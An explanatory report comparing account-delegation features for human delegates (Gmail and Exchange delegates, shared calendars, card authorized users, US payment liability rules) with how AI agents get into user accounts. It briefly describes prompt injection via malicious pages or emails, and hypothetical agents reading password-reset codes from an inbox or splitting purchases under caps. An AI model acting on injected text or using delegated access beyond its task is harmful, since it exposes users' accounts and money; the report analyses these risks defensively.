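# Human account-delegation features as models for AI agent access

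## What account delegation is, and how AI agents get into accounts today

In account delegation, the holder of an email, bank or other account lets someone else act in it, usually within limits. For example, an employer may have an assistant manage their email. With many mail services, the assistant signs in with their own name and password and opens the employer's mailbox from there, so the service can distinguish between the two people. The employer could instead give the job to an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, and let it work in a browser where the employer has already logged in. The mail service then receives clicks and keystrokes from the employer's session, with no reliable way to distinguish the agent's from the employer's.

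The account holder is the person whose account it is. A delegate is a person or AI agent allowed to act in the account on the account holder's behalf. The delegate's scope is what it may see and do, such as reading mail but not sending it. An audit log records who did what in the account and when, and revocation withdraws a delegate's access.

Delegated access, in the strict sense, means access under the delegate's own identity, which the service recognises as separate from the account holder's. Credential sharing means giving someone the account holder's own password or logged-in session. With credential sharing, the service cannot tell the delegate from the account holder, so it cannot restrict, log or cut off the delegate separately. If someone misuses a shared password, the account holder can change it, but this locks out everyone who had it, and the log still attributes every action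 to the account holder.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for AI agents. It requires that a service be able to verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the specific actions it attempts. Few of the ways AI agents now get into accounts meet all three conditions.

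### Three routes into an account

An AI agent can reach an account through the user's own session, through an OAuth grant (permission the user gives on a standard consent screen), or through an account of its own. Two consumer products released in September 2026, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, combine these routes. Both are personal AI agents that run on a computer in the company's cloud and keep working when the user is away. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises jobs such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and, once the user approves, starting a refund request for a television that has dropped in price since it was bought. Such jobs tend to involve accounts at companies that have made no arrangement for AI agents.

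Agents can also get into accounts through the user's own session. According to the technology site tbreak, Muse can use a browser when a service has no public API (a documented interface that outside software can connect to), and the user supplies the credentials. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password, a separate password manager.

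Both companies try to keep passwords hidden from the AI agent. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the login process in a related OpenAI product. A second model first checks the login request and its destination for signs of phishing. The agent then pauses while the user types the credentials into a secure form, which passes them straight to the cloud browser without showing them to the model. After the user logs in, the agent can keep working even if the user's computer is off. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse keeps credentials in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

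These precautions keep the password from leaking, but they do not limit what a logged-in browser can do, which is generally whatever the account holder can do. The danger is greater with an AI agent than with a human borrower of the same session because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a page or message and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection, where the text is in something like a malicious site or a user review, the main new threat to browsers with AI agents. OpenAI sensibly advises users of its ChatGPT agent feature to avoid sensitive logins, log out when done and clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions, which is roughly the advice one would give someone who had lent out a password.

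Meta sets finer limits on Muse. A separate program called Sentinel runs on the same virtual machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, and users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios they did not want Muse to ask about every small step, because people who get constant requests start to approve them by reflex. Muse also gives users a full audit trail of what it has done and plans to do.

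All of these controls are on Meta's side. When Muse works through a browser session, the website receives neither the limits nor the audit trail. South and colleagues, writing before Muse existed, called controls of this kind one-sided and illustrated the harm with a hypothetical case. A physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and opens every record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. With a description of the agent's limits, the portal could have flagged the video for a human to review.

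Manic (2026) notes in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* that Muse's web browsing appears as the user's own activity, and that only the engineering post, one of Meta's two documents, discloses this. A website may still suspect automation from the pattern of clicks or the machine's address, but it can hold only the account holder responsible. Axios reports that Resy, the restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. One retailer has gone to court over AI agents in its shoppers' accounts.

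An OAuth grant, by contrast, lets an application reach part of an account without the password, as when someone allows a scheduling app to read a calendar. Because the service issues the grant, it can identify which application holds it and cancel it without disturbing the account holder's own login. OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Where an app needs individual authorisation, the user picks an account, reviews the permissions that the app requests and approves the connection, and can disconnect it later; OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* gives the steps. A new dot has only its own virtual Linux computer, as Voorhees found on first trying one (*OpenAI’s Dots*, 2026), and it asks before using tools that its user has already connected to ChatGPT.

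Two sets of permissions therefore apply. The outside service decides what the grant covers, while ChatGPT's settings control when it may read from a connected account or act in it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that these settings do not change what the outside service has granted. For example, a user could set ChatGPT to ask before sending any email, even though the mail provider's grant lets it send at any time. If ChatGPT's setting failed, the provider would have no reason to stop the message. An OpenAI white paper on app security also explains that connected apps inherit the provider's permissions, so they cannot exceed the provider's own access rules.

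The main weakness of OAuth grants is that they exist only where a service has built an interface for them. Muse can set up its own connections where a public API is available, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, but it cannot connect this way to a service that has no API. A grant to an application also falls short of the recognition that South and colleagues want. The service's record will usually name ChatGPT, but it probably will not show whether the user had just typed a request or a dot acted alone overnight.

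The remaining route is to give the AI agent its own account. David Heinemeier Hansson, co-owner of the software company 37signals, tried this in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a program that gives an AI model its own machine, long-term memory and the ability to keep running. *Clankers with claws* (Heinemeier Hansson, 2026) describes how he isolated the agent from his personal data and logins, then asked it to join Fizzy, an app for shared task boards. The agent stopped because it had no email address, so he told it to sign up for one at Hey, his company's mail service. It did so on the first attempt and then joined Fizzy. Next he invited it to Basecamp, his company's project software, just as he would a colleague. The agent opened the invitation in its new mailbox, registered and greeted the people in the project's chat room.

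This comes closest to the human assistant with a separate login. The AI agent could reach only what its owner had invited it to, and he could have removed it without affecting his own account. The test was an easy one, though, because Hey and Basecamp are his own products, and Basecamp is made for groups of people to share work. An AI agent that opens its own account at a bank or a clinic can't reach its user's money or records unless the bank or clinic can link the two accounts. Basecamp also treated the agent as an ordinary user, and nothing in the invitation marked it as software or showed whose instructions it followed. Voorhees notes that a Muse, one of the new consumer products, can be a separate entity on Tailscale, a service for private networks between a person's devices. A dot, another of these products, could not be one in October 2026.

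### What went wrong for one operator

James Alcorn runs a personal AI agent that works for one person across their accounts, continuously and often unattended. It signs in as that person, using their existing credentials and sessions. *Delegated personal agents* (Alcorn, July 2026) describes the failures he encountered in real operation.

Logging in caused many of these problems. Where an employer managed the account, company policy blocked the API connector, so the AI agent had to use the company's sign-on page in a browser, which asked for a password and second factor again each time the session expired. The person had to be present to supply codes from an authenticator app, approve prompts on their phone, or retrieve codes from an inbox the agent could not read. Bot checks blocked the agent even when it was doing what its user had asked. When a browser had several sessions open, a "continue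 with" button could select the work identity instead of the personal one without warning, and the agent sometimes had to search receipts to learn which of two accounts held a subscription.

Other problems arose after login. Connectors granted full permission to send when the task only required reading, and the grants had no time limit tied to the task. Some tasks failed at the last step because it required an outside billing page that the AI agent's environment could not reach.

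Alcorn traces all this to a single gap, the lack of anything like OAuth for a delegate that works unattended in a person's place. An OAuth grant has a defined scope, can be revoked by the account holder and leaves an audit trail, but OAuth is designed for registered applications. The AI agent therefore has to borrow the person's credentials, which give it broad access and make it difficult to audit individual actions or revoke only part of that access.

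This is one operator's anonymised report, without counts, so it cannot show how common each failure is. Some of the failures are defences working as intended, such as a phone prompt that checks that a human is there. But a human assistant with a separate login would have avoided several of them, because the codes would go to the assistant's own phone and the assistant would never have to guess which identity the browser had picked. Those failures seem to come more from the borrowed identity than from the automation. A separate login alone would not get an AI agent past the bot checks.

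Alcorn tentatively offers six proposals, including a grant limited to particular actions and a set time, a signal that would help websites tell authorised AI agents from abusive bots, and a way for the account holder to approve a login from elsewhere. He identifies a drawback to each. For example, forgers would try to fake the signal, and a grant that requires approval for each action could be so tedious that people choose a broader one. He also says that extensions to OAuth may already do some of this, but that he has not checked.

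A review of 89 sources on how AI agents get authority to act suggests that his experience reflects a wider problem. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential action should be traceable to the human behind it, limited to what that human delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements from end to end.

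### Six questions for any arrangement

Banks, tax offices, clinics and mail providers have had to work out many of the same matters for human delegates. Their answers differ a good deal, and six questions bring out the differences:

1. Who is named? The service may know the delegate as a separate person, or it may know only the account holder.
2. What may the delegate do? This is the scope, and it matters whether the service enforces it or merely trusts the delegate to keep to it.
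3. What is always withheld? Some powers may stay with the account holder even if the account holder would gladly hand them over. One candidate is re-delegation, in which a delegate passes its authority on to another person or AI agent.
4. What is recorded? A log that puts every action under the account holder's name is of little help in a dispute over what the delegate did.
5. How does access end? The account holder may revoke it or it may expire, and some arrangements stop only when somebody remembers to change a password.
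6. Who pays for mistakes? Meta has a partial answer for Muse. Purchases through the payment service Link come with cover for damaged or lost items, price drops and certain returns, which may help with an unwanted pair of shoes but not with an email to the wrong person.

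## Email and calendar delegates

Gmail offers delegated access on both personal and work accounts. It handles identity well, but it is weaker at limiting how much of the mailbox a delegate can see and at ensuring that access has ended when people assume it has.

### Gmail

Google's *Delegate & collaborate on email* explains how to add a Gmail delegate. The account holder opens Gmail's settings on a computer, confirms their identity and enters the delegate's address. Google emails the delegate an invitation, which expires after a week if they don't accept it, and access can take up to 24 hours to begin. The mailbox then appears in the delegate's account menu and opens in a separate tab. Until the summer of 2026, delegates had to use the web version. Google's *Work with delegated Gmail accounts from mobile devices* (2026) announced support in the phone apps, which can also show the delegate's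 own mail and the account holder's in one inbox.

A personal account can have up to 10 delegates and a work or school account up to 1,000, of whom about 40 can use the mailbox at once. Google's developer page *Manage delegates* gives a limit of 25 for work accounts, but this is probably out of date, because Google repeated the 1,000 limit in June 2026.

At work, the delegate must belong to the same organisation, and an administrator decides whether employees may delegate. According to Google's *Let users delegate access to a Gmail account*, the administrator can also let employees name a group, such as the sales department, which counts as one delegate. The account holder then no longer chooses the individuals, because whoever adds a member to the group usually gives that person access to the mailbox too.

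Every Gmail delegate can read, send and delete messages, and view and add contacts. Gmail doesn't offer narrower access, such as reading without sending or seeing only the messages under one label.

Google does not let any delegate change the password, open the Google Account settings or chat as the account holder. Delegates also cannot save attachments to Drive, add photos from Google Photos, create tasks, or use Meet or client-side encryption from the mailbox. Google explains that delegation covers email only, so it leaves out sensitive settings and features that connect to other services. That does not obviously explain why delegates also lose autocorrect and spelling checks.

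Google still listed Gemini in Gmail, its built-in AI assistant, as unavailable to delegates in September 2026. A human assistant can't use it to summarise a long thread in an employer's inbox, though they could use it on their own mail.

Recipients cannot always tell that a delegate wrote to them. Google tells account holders that the delegate's address appears on messages the delegate sends. In an organisation, however, the administrator chooses whether messages show both addresses or only the account holder's by default, and can let users change this for their own mailboxes. If a reply shows only a lawyer's address, the client cannot tell that the lawyer's secretary wrote it.

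### Gmail access that outlasts its purpose

To remove a delegate, the account holder clicks "delete" beside the delegate's name in the settings. This does not affect the account holder's own login or the other delegates. Access continues after two other events that seem as though they should end it.

Google warns that a delegate can still get into an account after the account holder's password expires, and advises resetting the password or removing the delegate. This is partly because of the separate logins that make delegation useful, since the delegate never types the expired password. If a company lets a departing manager's password lapse and assumes that this closes the mailbox, the manager's assistant could go on reading and sending mail from it for months. By contrast, if the account is set to require a new password at the next sign-in, delegates get an error until the account holder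 has chosen one.

The other event is an administrator switching delegation off for the organisation, which suspends existing relationships without deleting them. Google notes that these relationships become active again at once if the administrator switches the feature back on. An assistant who had moved to another department in the meantime would regain access to their former manager's inbox, with no new invitation to alert anyone. An organisation that turned delegation off because of a security scare would need to review the old list of delegates before turning it on again.

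Someone other than the account holder may have added a delegate. Developers in an organisation can add delegates through the Gmail API if an administrator has given their software authority over the organisation's accounts. Google marks these delegates as accepted without sending a verification email. This is convenient when a company has hundreds of mailboxes to set up, but the delegate never confirms the invitation. Google advises anyone who finds a delegate they didn't add to change their password right away, and advises employees to ask their administrator as well.

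### Outlook and Exchange

In Outlook, an account holder whose mailbox runs on Exchange, Microsoft's mail server for organisations, sets a delegate's permission for each folder separately. A "reviewer" can read items, an "author" can also create items and change their own, and an "editor" can change or delete everything in the folder. An assistant could therefore be an editor of the calendar and have no access to the inbox.

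Outlook also hides items marked private from a delegate unless the account holder ticks a box that reveals them. The box covers every folder, so an account holder cannot reveal private appointments and keep private messages hidden. Someone with permission to read a folder may still be able to see its private items through a different mail program or through code, and Microsoft advises people not to rely on the marking to keep details secret. The marking is therefore a poor way to limit an AI agent, which may never use Outlook's own screens.

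Exchange separates reading from sending as well. An administrator can give someone "full access" to a mailbox, which lets them open it and manage its contents but not send from it. Sending requires one of two further permissions:

- With "send as", the message looks exactly as if the account holder had sent it.
- With "send on behalf", the recipient sees both names, in the form "Maria Lopez on behalf of David Chen".

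If a delegate has both permissions, Exchange uses "send as", so adding the more open permission does not make the delegate visible.

When an assistant sends a message under "send as", recipients outside the company may see only the account holder's name, but the organisation can identify the assistant from Exchange's mailbox audit log. The log sorts actions by whether the owner, a delegate or an administrator performed them. An administrator who has been given full access to a colleague's mailbox counts as a delegate when using it. Google's guidance for Gmail account holders mentions no comparable log, which leaves a personal user with little beyond the address on outgoing mail to show who sent it.

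Microsoft and Google have also made opposite choices about AI assistants in delegated mailboxes. Microsoft's *Delegate mailbox access for emails in M365 Copilot* announced that, from late September 2025, delegates could use Copilot, its AI assistant, on the emails in mailboxes they have permission to access. The feature is on by default and needs no change in permissions. An account holder who agreed years ago to let one colleague read their mail may now have that colleague using an AI system to read it too. Copilot gains no access that the colleague lacks, but it can search ten years of correspondence in seconds, which the account holder probably did not anticipate.

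### Shared calendars

Calendars have some of the most finely graded permissions in consumer software. Google Calendar offers four levels. The lowest shows only when the account holder is free or busy, the next shows event details, the third also allows editing events, and the highest adds control over who else can see the calendar. Outlook has similar levels, including one that shows the titles and locations of meetings but not their other details. Its highest level makes the other person a delegate who can handle meeting invitations for the account holder.

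The free-or-busy level is useful for scheduling. Someone arranging a meeting with a doctor needs to know that Tuesday at three is taken, but not which patient is coming. The same is true of an AI agent that only has to find a time. Google's highest level, by contrast, allows a form of re-delegation, since the person who holds it can share the calendar with others.

Microsoft has a different sort of limit for Copilot, which follows rules the user writes in plain language. With a feature introduced in spring 2026, Copilot can accept, follow or decline meetings in the user's own calendar and remove cancelled ones (Microsoft, 2026). A rule might tell it to always accept meetings from the user's manager when the user is free. An activity history groups Copilot's actions and, according to Microsoft, explains each one.

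A rule of this kind can express distinctions that a permission level cannot, such as between a manager's invitation and a salesperson's. But Copilot has to interpret the rule and could misread it, whereas the calendar server refuses any change from someone who may only view events. The explanations help a user spot a misreading afterwards, which will often be good enough for meetings because a wrongly accepted invitation is easy to decline.

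### Password resets and login codes

Mail is much harder to confine, because other services use a person's inbox to verify their identity. Suppose a shop owner adds an assistant as a Gmail delegate to answer customers. The assistant requests a password reset for the owner's airline account, opens the link the airline emails, chooses a new password and deletes the message. The assistant now controls an account that the owner never meant to share, and Gmail's delegate permissions allowed every step taken in the inbox.

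Google prevents a delegate from changing the Google account's password, but the delegate can still use the mailbox to reset passwords on other websites, such as those of an airline, pharmacy or online shop, if those sites allow resets by email. Some websites also send login codes by email. If the code is enough to log in, the delegate does not need to reset the password, so the account holder's password keeps working and gives no sign of the access. Accounts that also require an authenticator app or a passkey are safer because a delegate cannot log in with access to the mailbox alone.

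Making the delegate read-only would not solve the problem, because an Outlook reviewer who can see the inbox can still read a code or follow a link. Unlike an editor, the reviewer cannot delete the evidence afterward. Permission to send is less dangerous here than permission to read, because a delegate who could send but not read would never see the code or link.

A human assistant who did this would risk being fired or prosecuted, and most would never think of it. An AI agent could do it without anyone intending harm. If it reaches a login page during a task and has the user's mail open, fetching the code from the inbox looks like the next step. One obstacle for Alcorn's personal agent was that codes went to an inbox it could not read. Giving it that inbox would have fixed the problem but removed a check that the user was present. A malicious email could exploit the same access through prompt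 injection.

Account holders can reduce the exposure, though not easily. They could use a separate, undelegated address for their important accounts, but they would have to change the address at every bank and shop. In Outlook they could have a rule move reset messages to a folder the delegate cannot open, but the rule would have to recognise every company's wording, and one missed message could let the delegate reset a password. Gmail delegates see the whole mailbox, so sorting messages under labels does not help. It is safer to delegate a separate mailbox, such as one for customer enquiries, whose address is not used to log in to any other account.

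### How AI agents connect to mail

An AI agent usually accesses email through an OAuth grant to the user's mailbox or through a mailbox of its own. *Agent Account vs Delegated OAuth*, by de Mello, compares the two for customers of Nylas, which sells mailboxes for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. The table compares both options with the delegate feature for human users.

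| | Human delegate | OAuth grant to an AI agent | AI agent's own mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity the mail service sees | A separate person | The account holder, plus the application that holds the grant | A separate account |
| Mail it can read | The whole mailbox in Gmail, chosen folders in Outlook | Whatever the grant covers, often the whole mailbox | Only what people send or forward to it |
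| Sender that recipients see | The account holder, often with the delegate | The account holder | The AI agent |
| Reset links for the user's accounts | Yes, if it can read the inbox | Yes, if the grant covers the text of messages | No, unless someone forwards them |
| How access ends | The account holder or an administrator removes the delegate | The user revokes the grant | The operator deletes the mailbox |

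An AI agent that answers customers or sends notices is safer with its own mailbox than with access to other people's. Its own mailbox starts with no private correspondence that a malicious email could trick the agent into leaking, and deleting that one account ends the agent's email access. Someone who has instead connected an agent to five mailboxes through OAuth must revoke five grants, and any they miss stays active.

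But a personal assistant often needs the user's existing mail to do tasks such as sorting the inbox, and a reply from an unfamiliar address may confuse a client. De Mello, whose employer has an interest in selling separate mailboxes, accepts that this work requires access to the user's own. Forwarding is a possible compromise. The user could send the agent only the three messages about a trip, for example. This gives the agent narrower access than Gmail allows a human delegate, but the user has to do some of the sorting by hand.

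OAuth grants can also be narrower than Gmail delegation. One Google permission lets an app send mail but not read any, and another lets it see messages' headers and labels but not their text. The second can still expose login codes, because some companies put them in the subject line. An agent that answers questions about the user's mail will need the full text.

Google is now steering AI agents towards its own servers for access to Gmail, Calendar and other Workspace products. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced the servers' general release on 24 November 2026. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and include user confirmations, audit logging and administrator controls. In Calendar, agents can search, create, change and delete events and reply to invitations.

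The Gmail server separates drafting from sending, which Gmail delegation does not. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found that at release the server could search and read mail, write drafts, apply labels and move messages to the trash, while sending, replying and forwarding required partner access. Anthropic's connector for Claude was already advertised as able to send mail, so an agent's access depended on which company had built it as well as on what the user wanted. Google may change these limits at any time. Still, letting an agent write drafts that only the user can send is a sensible middle level of access, and many people would like to have it for a new human assistant.

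From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require any tool driven by an AI agent to use these servers, and they forbid disguising an agent to avoid the rule. Developers can declare that an application uses AI by ticking a box when they register it. This gives Google a statement that an AI agent is connecting, which it often lacked under the earlier arrangement, though at first it has only the developer's word. The terms also require developers to delete Workspace data when the user disconnects, whereas no mail provider can make a human assistant forget what they have read.

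A user could in principle add an AI agent as a Gmail delegate by opening a Google account for it and inviting that address. The agent would then have a separate identity and no ability to change the user's password, and the user could remove it with a click. It could also read the whole inbox, including password-reset links, and send and delete mail. Google consistently describes delegates as people, and its new terms may not allow an agent to work this way.

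Google is also testing other arrangements inside organisations. In August 2026 it began rolling out a beta of "identity attribution" in Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office tasks (Google, 2026). Administrators can also require a user's approval for sensitive steps in Workspace Studio. In October, *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) introduced a general Gemini agent for the workplace. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reported that the agent works across Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365, but that only enterprise customers in a private preview can use it.

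### AI agents in Microsoft's directory

Microsoft has gone further towards treating an AI agent as a member of staff. Most agents in Microsoft 365 still work for a signed-in user and can see only what that user can see. Microsoft calls this "delegated access", which is misleading if one thinks of a human delegate, because the agent performs actions as if the user were performing them, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*. An agent can also run as an application with its own permissions. Microsoft's example is an agent with "send-as" permission on a mailbox. Recipients would see no more sign of that agent than of a human delegate with the same permission.

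The newer option, still in preview, is what Microsoft calls an AI teammate, which has its own mailbox, calendar and entry in the company directory, where it can appear under a named manager. Microsoft describes the teammate's account as a user account that an administrator creates and links to the agent. The directory labels the account as an agent's, whereas the ordinary Basecamp account that Heinemeier Hansson's agent opened had no such label. People outside the company do not see the directory, so they can judge only from the agent's name and address.

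Microsoft places limits on these accounts that do not apply to human employees. According to Microsoft, the account cannot have a password or passkey, so nobody can lend out its password, and it can sign in only through the one agent identity it belongs to. It also cannot hold privileged administrator roles. Deleting the agent also deletes its account, which avoids the kind of leftover access that Gmail allows when a password expires.

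Administrators grant an AI teammate its own access to mailboxes, calendars and files, much as they would for a new employee, and it does not inherit the access of whoever is talking to it. It may therefore be possible to give one access to an executive's calendar and a single mail folder but not the rest of the inbox. That would come closest to a human Outlook delegate, because the AI would have a separate identity and the mail server would enforce the limit. Private individuals have no equivalent, since AI teammates require a company directory and a place in Microsoft's preview programme.

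Separate access also creates a risk of disclosure. Microsoft describes the agent's access as persistent and cumulative, and warns that anyone who can talk to the agent may get answers based on everything the agent can access. If a finance director forwards it an email about planned redundancies, the agent might later draw on that email when answering a colleague in another team, whereas a good human assistant would know to keep it confidential. To reduce the risk, Microsoft relies on existing company policies and sensitivity labels, and for some of its own agents it filters out irrelevant material before it reaches the model. Microsoft does not control how other companies' agents behave, and it advises new users to start with material that is not sensitive.

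Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data, logs requests from an AI agent's user account as coming from a user, so its logs identify agents less clearly than the directory does. Microsoft tells administrators to match these entries against the sign-in logs to find out whether the user was a person or an agent.

Even so, companies are adopting these tools quickly. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its agent management system, since the system launched in May. Most of these may not be AI teammates, because agents without a mailbox can also be registered. Microsoft is extending its agent identities to agents built on other companies' platforms, including Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It has also announced controls that let a security team restrict a risky agent on an employee's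 computer without restricting the employee's own access.

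## Authorized users on payment cards

Card issuers' contracts and US law set out in some detail who pays when a delegate makes a mistake, while email services say little about this. An authorized user may spend on someone else's card account without owing the debt to the issuer, the bank or company that provides the card. Parents often add a child who is leaving for college, and adults add elderly relatives, although some banks sell separate cards for carers.

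Chase's *Difference between an authorized user and joint account holder* explains that each joint holder is responsible for payments and in many cases neither can leave without closing the whole account. Few issuers offer joint credit cards. An authorized user gets a card but doesn't own the account or owe the debt, and the account holder can remove them. Apple Card offers both arrangements. A "co-owner" is individually liable for the entire balance, while a "participant" can spend but isn't responsible for paying. If a student who is a participant spends $900, the parent who owns the account owes it.

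Capital One's *Understanding personal credit card user roles* lists what each person on an account can do. An authorized user can make purchases, take cash advances, make one-time payments towards the bill, and view and dispute their own transactions. They earn rewards for the account but cannot redeem them. An "account manager" can see everyone's transactions, redeem the rewards, set up automatic payments and add authorized users. This is a limited form of re-delegation, because an account manager cannot appoint another account manager. Neither role makes the person liable for the debt.

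Issuers want to know who authorized users are. American Express, for example, asks for an additional user's legal name, address, date of birth and Social Security or tax number, and verifies their identity under anti-money-laundering rules. The user must be at least 13. An AI agent has no date of birth, so it cannot be added to an account this way. To pay by card, an agent must use either a card issued to a human or one of the newer arrangements that the card networks have built.

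### Caps, alerts and removal

American Express lets the account holder cap an additional user's purchases at as little as $200 per billing period. The cap applies to that user's card number, so it does not affect the account holder's own spending. The account holder can also see each person's charges separately.

The cap is useful for slowing down a teenager's spending, but it does not limit what the account holder can end up owing. The account holder agrees to pay every charge, including those above the cap. According to American Express' *Share Benefits of Membership*, the cap may not apply to charges such as restaurant tips, recurring bills, taxi fares and purchases abroad. In some cases this is because the merchant gets approval for less than it finally charges. For example, a restaurant may get approval for a $60 meal and later submit $72 with the tip. Refunds do not restore any of the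 allowance, and a change to the cap may not take effect until the next billing period.

Apple instead lets the owner set a maximum for each transaction, so the participant can still reach the account's full credit limit through repeated purchases. With a limit of $50, for example, forty purchases of $49 would come to $1,960. Few people would split their spending this way, but an AI agent could do it easily. The owner can also get an alert when a single purchase or the participant's monthly total passes a chosen amount, and can lock the participant's card.

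Chase does not let account holders cap an authorized user's spending on most of its personal cards. Chase's *Setting a spending limit for authorized users* suggests that families agree on a limit among themselves, review transactions regularly and set alerts. Account holders generally cannot see an itemised list of each user's transactions on a personal card, which makes review harder. On Chase's Ink business cards, the owner can set a limit for each employee, so Chase evidently has the technology to enforce a cap and has chosen not to offer it to most families.

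Chase is not unusual in this. WTOP's *Credit Cards That Let You Set Spending Limits for Authorized Users* (2026) found that Citi offers caps on only one consumer card, its Costco card, and that Barclays offers only a per-transaction limit. Tsosie, Karp and Young contacted several major issuers for *Which Credit Cards Let You Set a Spending Limit for Authorized Users?* and also found that caps were rare on consumer cards, but available on employee cards nearly everywhere. Neither survey lists Capital One among the issuers with consumer caps, but Capital One tells account holders on its own page that they can limit other users' spending, and that page is the better source on its cards.

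Removing an authorized user is usually simple. Capital One lets the account holder do it in the app. A removed user cannot be added back, so Capital One suggests locking the card instead if the break may be temporary. Chase requires a phone call or a secure message, after which the user's card stops working.

### Credit cards and Regulation Z

Issuers' terms cover people the account holder has added. US federal law covers anyone else who might use the card, and also governs cases where someone with permission exceeds it. For credit cards, the rule is Regulation Z, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official comments. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* covers liability.

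Regulation Z limits an account holder's liability for "unauthorized use" to $50 or the value taken before the issuer receives notice, whichever is less. Use is unauthorized only if the person had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the account holder received no benefit.

Actual authority comes from what the account holder told the person to do. Implied authority covers what the person reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of someone who asks for a document to be sent by overnight mail without naming a courier, which leaves that choice to the person sending it. Apparent authority exists when the account holder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the person has permission.

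Suppose a father gives his son a credit card and tells him to buy only petrol, but the son buys headphones. The son had no actual authority to buy them, but the shop had no way to know that. Under the CFPB's comments, an account holder who gives someone a card and authority to make purchases is liable if that person exceeds the authority, unless the account holder has already told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The $50 limit therefore does not protect the father.

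If a thief uses an authorized user's card, the issuer cannot charge that user even the $50 a cardholder could owe, because federal law does not treat the user as a cardholder. State law determines whether authorized users could owe the issuer for their own purchases.

The account holder owes nothing when a person without authority orders goods over the internet using only the card number and other details printed on the card. If an AI agent orders something its user did not want, the user's liability therefore depends largely on whether the agent had "authority" to place the order.

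### Debit cards and Regulation E

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. It is more generous to the consumer in one respect, because a transfer can be unauthorised if the person who made it lacked actual authority, whatever anyone else believed. But CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished the access device", which means a card, a code or any other means of getting into the account to make a transfer. The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

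If an account holder lends a neighbour a debit card and PIN to withdraw $100 and the neighbour takes $600, the account holder is liable to the bank for all of it. The CFPB describes the account holder as "fully liable" and gives family members and co-workers as examples of such borrowers.

The account holder would have been better off if a stranger had stolen the card. *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, limits the loss to $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days after learning of the theft. After that, it can rise to $500. A consumer who doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows them can also lose whatever the thief takes between then and the report, if reporting on time would have prevented it.

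Fraud and robbery are exceptions to the exclusion. If a con artist tricks someone into handing over a card, the law does not treat the victim as having lent it. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* apply the same principle to payments made with login details that a third party obtained through a data breach or deception.

The regulation's text does not make clear whether this exception covers prompt injection. If a malicious web page persuades an AI agent to send money to a stranger, the stranger has committed fraud but may never have obtained the card or password, which the consumer willingly gave to the agent. A bank could argue that the consumer furnished the access device and must bear the loss, while the consumer could argue that the fraudster really initiated the transfer.

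### Why notice to the bank matters so much

Under both regulations, telling the bank changes who pays for the delegate's later transactions. If the account holder phones the bank on Tuesday to say that the neighbour may no longer use the card, and the neighbour withdraws another $200 on Wednesday, the $200 is an unauthorised transfer. Monday's $600 remains the account holder's loss, even though the neighbour broke a clear instruction. Telling the neighbour on Monday to give the card back would not have been enough, because liability depends on what the bank knew.

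The rules make notice easy to give. A consumer can notify a bank in person, by phone or in writing, and the notice counts once the consumer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if the right employee never sees it. A letter about a debit card counts as notice when the consumer posts it. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, someone else can give notice on the consumer's behalf, though the bank may ask for proof that they are acting for the consumer. A bank can also have notice without being contacted if it learns of circumstances that would lead it to believe a transfer is unauthorised.

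A user who disconnects an AI agent will probably do so in the agent's own settings, which notifies OpenAI or Meta but not the bank. If a purchase still goes through, perhaps because the card details remain saved somewhere the agent can reach, the bank can say that nobody told it the user had withdrawn permission. A cautious user would also notify the bank.

A bank can stop a neighbour from making purchases by cancelling the one card the neighbour has. But if an AI agent has been paying with the account holder's own card number, the bank cannot distinguish its purchases from the account holder's. The only reliable way to stop the agent is to replace the card, which also interrupts every subscription that uses the old one.

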